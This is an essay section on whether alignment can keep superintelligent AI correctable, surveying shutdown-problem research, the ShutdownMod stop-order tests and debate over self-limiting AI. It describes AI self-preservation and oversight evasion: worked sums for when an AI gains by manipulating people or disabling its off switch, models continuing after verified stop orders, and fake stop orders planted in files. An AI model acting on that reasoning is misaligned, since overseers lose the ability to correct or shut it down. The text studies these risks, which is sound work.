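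## If behaviour converges, what can alignment still change?

Developers will have to decide how much effort to put into alignment long before anyone could run such experiments for centuries. What that effort can achieve depends on which row of the first section's table is correct. If AIs didn't converge at all, alignment would still determine their goals, though mistakes would be less dangerous. If AIs converged on the same means or eventually lost their original goals, alignment's effect would be harder to determine.

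### The same industry for a different purpose

Suppose Carer, another superintelligent and fully autonomous AI, has the final goal that people live long lives and make their own choices. Like Keeper and Burner, it builds mines, chip plants and power stations. But Carer uses them to run hospitals and grow food, while Keeper uses them to print books. If AIs converge only on means, people still have good reason to care which final goal an AI has.

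But a large industry can harm people whatever its purpose. Waste heat from fusion plants releasing about 85 times as much energy as people use now would warm the Earth's surface by roughly 1 °C, no matter what the energy was used for. Solar farms averaging 10 watts per square metre would need all the land on Earth to supply 75 times today's energy use.

Carer would face the same physics whatever its purpose, but its purpose would affect how much it built and where. Carer would see lost farmland as a harm, so it would have reason to stop early or move its industry into space, where nearly all the sunlight goes. Keeper would care about the farmland only if losing it meant fewer books. Makers therefore have to align how an AI weighs side effects as well as its main purpose.

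### Override as a cost

If people objected to Carer's plans for their land, it would matter whether they could still stop Carer. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that people's power to override an AI is a disadvantage to the AI whatever its goal. The argument applies if the goal takes time to achieve, the AI regards the goal as settled, and the AI expects no benefit from being corrected.

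Suppose Keeper expects to save 100 million books if nobody interferes. There is a 10 per cent chance that people will override it, which would lose 50 million of them. The override then costs Keeper 5 million books on average. Burner would do a similar sum about the books it expected to destroy. Keeper could accept this cost, make itself indispensable, influence people so that they were less likely to intervene, or take away their power to do so. Clark calculates the net gain from each alternative to acceptance as

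R = q × Δ − c − p × (d′ − d)

Here q is the chance of success, Δ is what success recovers, c is the loss from trying, and p is the chance of provoking an override that would not otherwise have happened. The average loss from the existing risk is d, and d′ is the loss if Keeper provokes people. Suppose an influence campaign uses up half a million books and has an even chance of recovering 4 million. If it has a 10 per cent chance of provoking an override that loses 50 million, Keeper loses 3 million on average by trying. If that chance is 2 per cent, Keeper gains 600,000 on average. The expected loss from an override therefore gives Keeper a motive to influence people, but the motive may be too weak to act on. A well-behaved AI that people hardly ever wanted to override would have little to gain from trying.

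Good intentions might not remove the motive. If Carer's goal really required people to flourish, killing them would defeat it, but Carer could still manipulate the few people in charge of the off switch. Suppose 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people have that power, and Carer's goal is to maximise the sum of everyone's welfare. Even if manipulation ruined the lives of all 8,000, the total would fall by only a millionth, and Carer might be able to raise it by more than that once it was free from interference.

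Clark allows for exceptions. An AI might treat people's informed control as something it must never violate, or count the loss of accountable government as a harm to everyone. It might also value oversight because overseers catch its mistakes. Makers who want to keep the power to correct an AI therefore can't rely on its concern for human welfare. They need to give it one of these reasons to accept correction, or a goal that correction wouldn't interfere with.

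### Goals that end

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) lists several proposals for AIs that would accept shutdown, including giving them goals with a time limit. If Keeper cared only about books saved by the end of this year, it would have no use for a chip plant that took ten years to build, or for control of a country fifty years from now.

The main difficulty is that the same one-year limit would make Keeper bad at long tasks. It wouldn't repair a library roof that was sure to last until December but would leak the following March. People could give Keeper a new one-year goal every January, but it would then still depend on them. If Keeper set its own goals, it would need a lasting standard for choosing them, and the usual reasons to gather power would return. A 500-year limit would let it plan properly but would also give it a reason to resist shutdown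 for most of that time.

### Agents unsure of their goals

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes a different idea, which is to make an AI uncertain about its goal. An AI that is sure of its goal has reason to resist reprogramming, but one still trying to find out what people want can learn from their attempt to reprogram it.

Suppose Carer thinks a plan has a 95 per cent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 5 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm. If nobody can stop the plan, it is worth 4.5 units on average. If people always stop it when it would do harm, it is worth 9.5. Carer would want to keep the off switch even if people wrongly stopped one good plan in a hundred, because those mistakes would lower the average by only about 0.1 units.

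However, after studying people for a century, Carer might become confident enough to put the chance of harm at 1 in 10,000. The off switch would then save 0.01 units on average but still lose 0.1, so Carer would do better without it. If Carer had misunderstood people all along, its confidence would make the mistake harder to correct.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that an agent could also care about people's requests for their own sake. Thorstad's dog wants to eat the disgusting things it finds on walks, but drops them when told to. An AI could likewise prefer to keep running and still prefer to stop when asked. This reason to stop wouldn't weaken as the AI learned more. But its makers would have to instil this care reliably, along with the understanding that manipulating people into not asking also counts as resisting shutdown.

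### Agents that don't try to run longer

The philosopher Elliott Thornley looks for a condition simple enough to train into an AI even if its other goals turn out wrong. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes agents with "preferences only between same-length trajectories", or POST-agents. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until the agent receives a signal to shut down. The agent prefers some trajectories to others of the same length, but has no preference between trajectories of different lengths.

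Suppose Keeper can save 1 million books today, or spend the day disabling its off switch and save none. If it is still running tomorrow, it will save another 2 million. Disabling the switch raises its chance of running tomorrow from 10 to 90 per cent. An agent that maximised the expected number of books saved would disable the switch, because it would expect to save 1.8 million books that way and only 1.2 million otherwise. A POST-agent would compare the two plans separately for each length of life. Leaving the switch alone saves 1 million more books whether Keeper stops tonight or tomorrow night, so it would leave the switch alone, as would a POST-agent that wanted to burn books.

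A machine with this indifference could still look after itself. A POST-agent has reason to avoid fires and replace worn parts, because breaking down is different from receiving the shutdown signal. Thornley's example is a rubbish-collecting robot that waits for a gap in the traffic. A fully autonomous Keeper could in principle maintain itself for centuries and still stop when people told it to.

Cullen and colleagues have tested a training method for this. Their agents moved around small grids collecting coins, and could press a button to delay shutdown. The agents earned less reward if they kept choosing the same shutdown time, and they had no memory of their earlier choices. On new grids, two types of agent scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality between shutdown times, where 1 is perfect. A language model choosing among written options scored 0.96. For each shutdown time they chose, the two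 types of grid agent collected 11 and 18 per cent more of the available coins than agents with ordinary training.

That last comparison doesn't count the coins an agent loses by stopping early, and this loss is Thorstad's main objection. If a short life yields 2 coins and a long one 4, a neutral agent picks each half the time and averages 3, while an ordinary agent gets 4. If the long life yielded 400 coins, the neutral agent would average 201 and the ordinary agent would get 400. Thornley answers that in real situations every option leaves some chance of every length of life. A POST-agent can then still make investments that pay off later, if its makers set up its preferences correctly. Even so, it will miss opportunities that depend on staying in operation longer.

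POST-agents can also be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 legally or steal $2 and almost certainly get shut down, losing the chance to make another $100. It steals because, for any given lifespan, stealing earns more. Thornley replies that people could shut it down and train it to dislike theft. That works for theft but not for reckless acts that nobody can undo, and it requires people who still know how to retrain the machine. A POST-agent might also block its off switch by accident, or build other agents that resist shutdown on its behalf. Thornley thinks such cases would be rare or easy to guard against. But a self-maintaining AI would go on building new parts for centuries, so even rare failures would matter.

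It may be possible to convert an AI's existing goal into a corrigible one. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a method that does this for nearly any goal without loss of performance. The agent predicts the reward for each action as if it could prevent changes to its goal without losing any reward, so it gains nothing by actually preventing them. Thornley criticises two earlier proposals because their agents plan as if nobody will ever shut them down. Such agents have no reason to keep the off switch working, and they start long projects even when shutdown is near. The agents in *Corrigibility Transformation* may have a similar weakness, since they too plan as if nobody will interfere.

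### Whose orders count?

Any AI that accepts shutdown needs a way to tell whose orders to accept. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven current models would obey an order to stop during coding and other computer tasks. The models could check a digital signature to verify the order. Across 63,000 tests, they failed to comply 0.8, 3.6 and 1.4 per cent of the time on the three sets of tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate on any one set, at 11.7 per cent. Some models confirmed the signature and carried on anyway, often to finish the work.

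Without signatures, Qwen's failure rate on those tasks rose to 47.5 per cent, and Claude Fable 5's rose from zero to 23 per cent. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake stop orders in files the models had to read. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually obeyed genuine orders, stopped for 26 of 32 fake ones, while Fable 5 stopped for only one. An AI that stops for anybody is easy to sabotage, but making it more suspicious may lead it to ignore its real overseers.

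Signatures help with this, but over 500 years the people who hold the key will die, their governments may fall, and someone could steal the key. Corrigibility preserves human control only as long as the right people can still give the orders.

### Would a nearly corrigible AI improve itself?

Christiano hopes that makers won't have to get corrigibility exactly right. He argues that an AI which roughly tries to do what its overseers want, including accepting correction, would tend to become more corrigible over time. For example, if Carer noticed that it had been leaving awkward details out of its reports, it would tell its overseers, because they would want to know, and help them fix the fault. Christiano compares the acceptable starting points to a broad basin, where anything that starts on the slopes moves towards the middle.

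A commenter compared this to a space probe that engineers can reprogram only by radio. They can replace a clumsy program as long as the probe's receiver works, but if they send a program that breaks the receiver, they can no longer fix the probe. Christiano's claim is therefore most plausible for faults that leave intact the AI's wish to be corrected.

A critic described how an AI could lose that wish without noticing. The AI decides to help its supervisor unless the supervisor someday tries to hurt somebody else it cares about. The exception seems harmless because it will probably never apply, but the AI is no longer corrigible. The critic admitted that this was a made-up story about a very human-like AI, and added that the argument for the basin seemed to rest on such a story too. Nobody has a reliable way to measure corrigibility, so the AI would have to understand the idea, want to satisfy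 it and examine itself honestly.

For a long-running AI, Christiano's process also depends on people. If Carer gradually influenced its overseers to want less control, it could do exactly what they wanted while becoming harder to correct. Selection among Carer's parts could also weaken those that look for faults. The process could correct a great deal of drift, but only if it did so faster than the drift accumulated and kept its own mechanisms working.

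### What is a delay worth?

If step five of the substrate-needs argument is true, Carer will eventually lose its concern for people, and alignment could only postpone the loss. But a delay of 200 years would outlast everyone alive today, and it could also give people time to escape the danger. If Carer had a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning against people each year, the risk would be about 39 per cent over 500 years, but about 2 per cent if they switched it off after 20 years.

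Carlsmith counts the alignment problem as solved if people have built superintelligent agents and can safely get the main benefits of their abilities, without AIs having seized control. He distinguishes this from "permanent safety", in which people never lose control to AIs. Solving alignment in his sense doesn't guarantee safety even for the next few decades, since a more reckless developer could still cause a disaster. Carlsmith thinks trying to settle the whole future in advance means trying to control too much. He wants safe superintelligent help with the problems that come next, including whether it is safe to build anything more powerful. If an AI tried its hardest and couldn't find a safe way to build it, people wouldn't have found one by themselves either.

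On this view, Landry and Ellen's argument would rule out permanent safety for fully autonomous AIs, but not a solution in Carlsmith's sense. People could ask an aligned AI to check the argument and, if it is sound, to help them avoid depending on fully autonomous AIs.

The delay would be worth much less if people handed everything over to AI in the meantime. Carlsmith notes that an AI can misbehave more effectively if people have already put it in charge of security or the armed forces. After 200 years in which Carer had run every farm and power station, people might not know how to live without it, so switching it off would be much harder than after 20 years.

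### Would an aligned AI limit itself?

Some critics of substrate-needs convergence think an aligned AI would solve the problem itself. If people can foresee that its goals will drift, so can a superintelligence that cares about them. It could adopt the restarts and fixed end dates that commenters had suggested, stop improving itself, simplify itself, or refuse to automate some of the jobs needed to maintain it. One critic imagined an AI that helped humanity for 20 years and then flew into the Sun.

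Petillo reports the reply that an AI which held itself back would be overtaken by one that didn't. To prevent this, the careful AI would need great power to stop anyone from building the other one. The critic answered that an aligned AI would have good reason to stop them, and that needing some power didn't mean it would lose control of itself.

Another participant summarized the dispute as y = x^a − x^b, where y is the AI's effect on the world and x is its capability. Here a is how fast the AI's ability to control itself grows with capability, and b is how fast the amount it has to control grows. If a is 2 and b is 3, an AI with a capability of 0.5 has a small good effect (0.125), while one with a capability of 2 has a bad effect (−4). With these values, an AI would be beneficial only if its capability stayed below 1, which might be too low to stop a dangerous rival. Under this formula,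 defenders have to show that b is greater than a and that a safe AI would be too weak. The participant didn't know how to prove either claim.

Timing would matter too. An AI still inside a laboratory could persuade its makers not to release it. If it had already spread around the world, shutting itself down might make things worse, because only the parts that resisted the order would keep running. Landry goes further, comparing an aligned superintelligence to a nuclear bomb that tries to contain its own explosion. This comparison assumes that the AI has no time to act, but even Landry expects the drift to take generations.

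Landry also doubts that anyone could build an AI that cared about people in every situation, rather than one that met the particular goals its makers had specified. This is a fair challenge to the critics, because an AI's response to its own drift would depend on exactly what it cared about. If Keeper expected its successor merely to neglect books, it would gain nothing by shutting down, since it couldn't save books then either. It would restart from a clean copy if it could, and otherwise keep going as long as possible. Carer would have a strong reason to shut down if it expected its successor to kill people. To get an AI to limit itself, its makers would therefore need to make it care about what happened after it had changed, and build it so that it could still shut down.

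### The policies that follow

Those who accept the whole substrate-needs argument conclude that nobody should ever build a fully autonomous AI. Petillo proposes a permanent boundary, with clear legal limits on what developers may build and a requirement that they prove their systems are safe. The limits could loosen as understanding improved, but the boundary would remain. Other safety advocates want much of this too, but the main difference is that Petillo would put international coordination first, instead of using it to gain time for alignment research. People could still get many benefits from narrower AIs, though perhaps more slowly. If the argument is wrong, a permanent ban could deprive them of benefits that they might have had safely.

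Others would align superintelligent AIs first and use them to deal with later dangers. This makes sense if AIs can preserve their goals and aligned ones can compete by copying their rivals' strategies. It is very risky if developers can't tell whether their AIs are aligned. Carlsmith, who focuses on this approach, also thinks people should be willing to delay or give up some of the benefits if going ahead would be too dangerous.

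People could also combine alignment with limits on competition and autonomy. Clark describes alignment work as keeping the veto "cheap to pay and expensive to evade". Keeping AIs dependent on people would help with this, since people would retain their bargaining power and keep choosing which machines to copy. Treaties between rival developers would reduce the pressure to automate the remaining human jobs.

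This combination doesn't require anyone to settle step five first, which is a considerable advantage. But it would be expensive to maintain, and a persuasive AI might talk people into giving up their remaining jobs. If Cotra is right that self-sufficient AI is plausible within five to ten years, governments would also have to decide soon which jobs to reserve for people.
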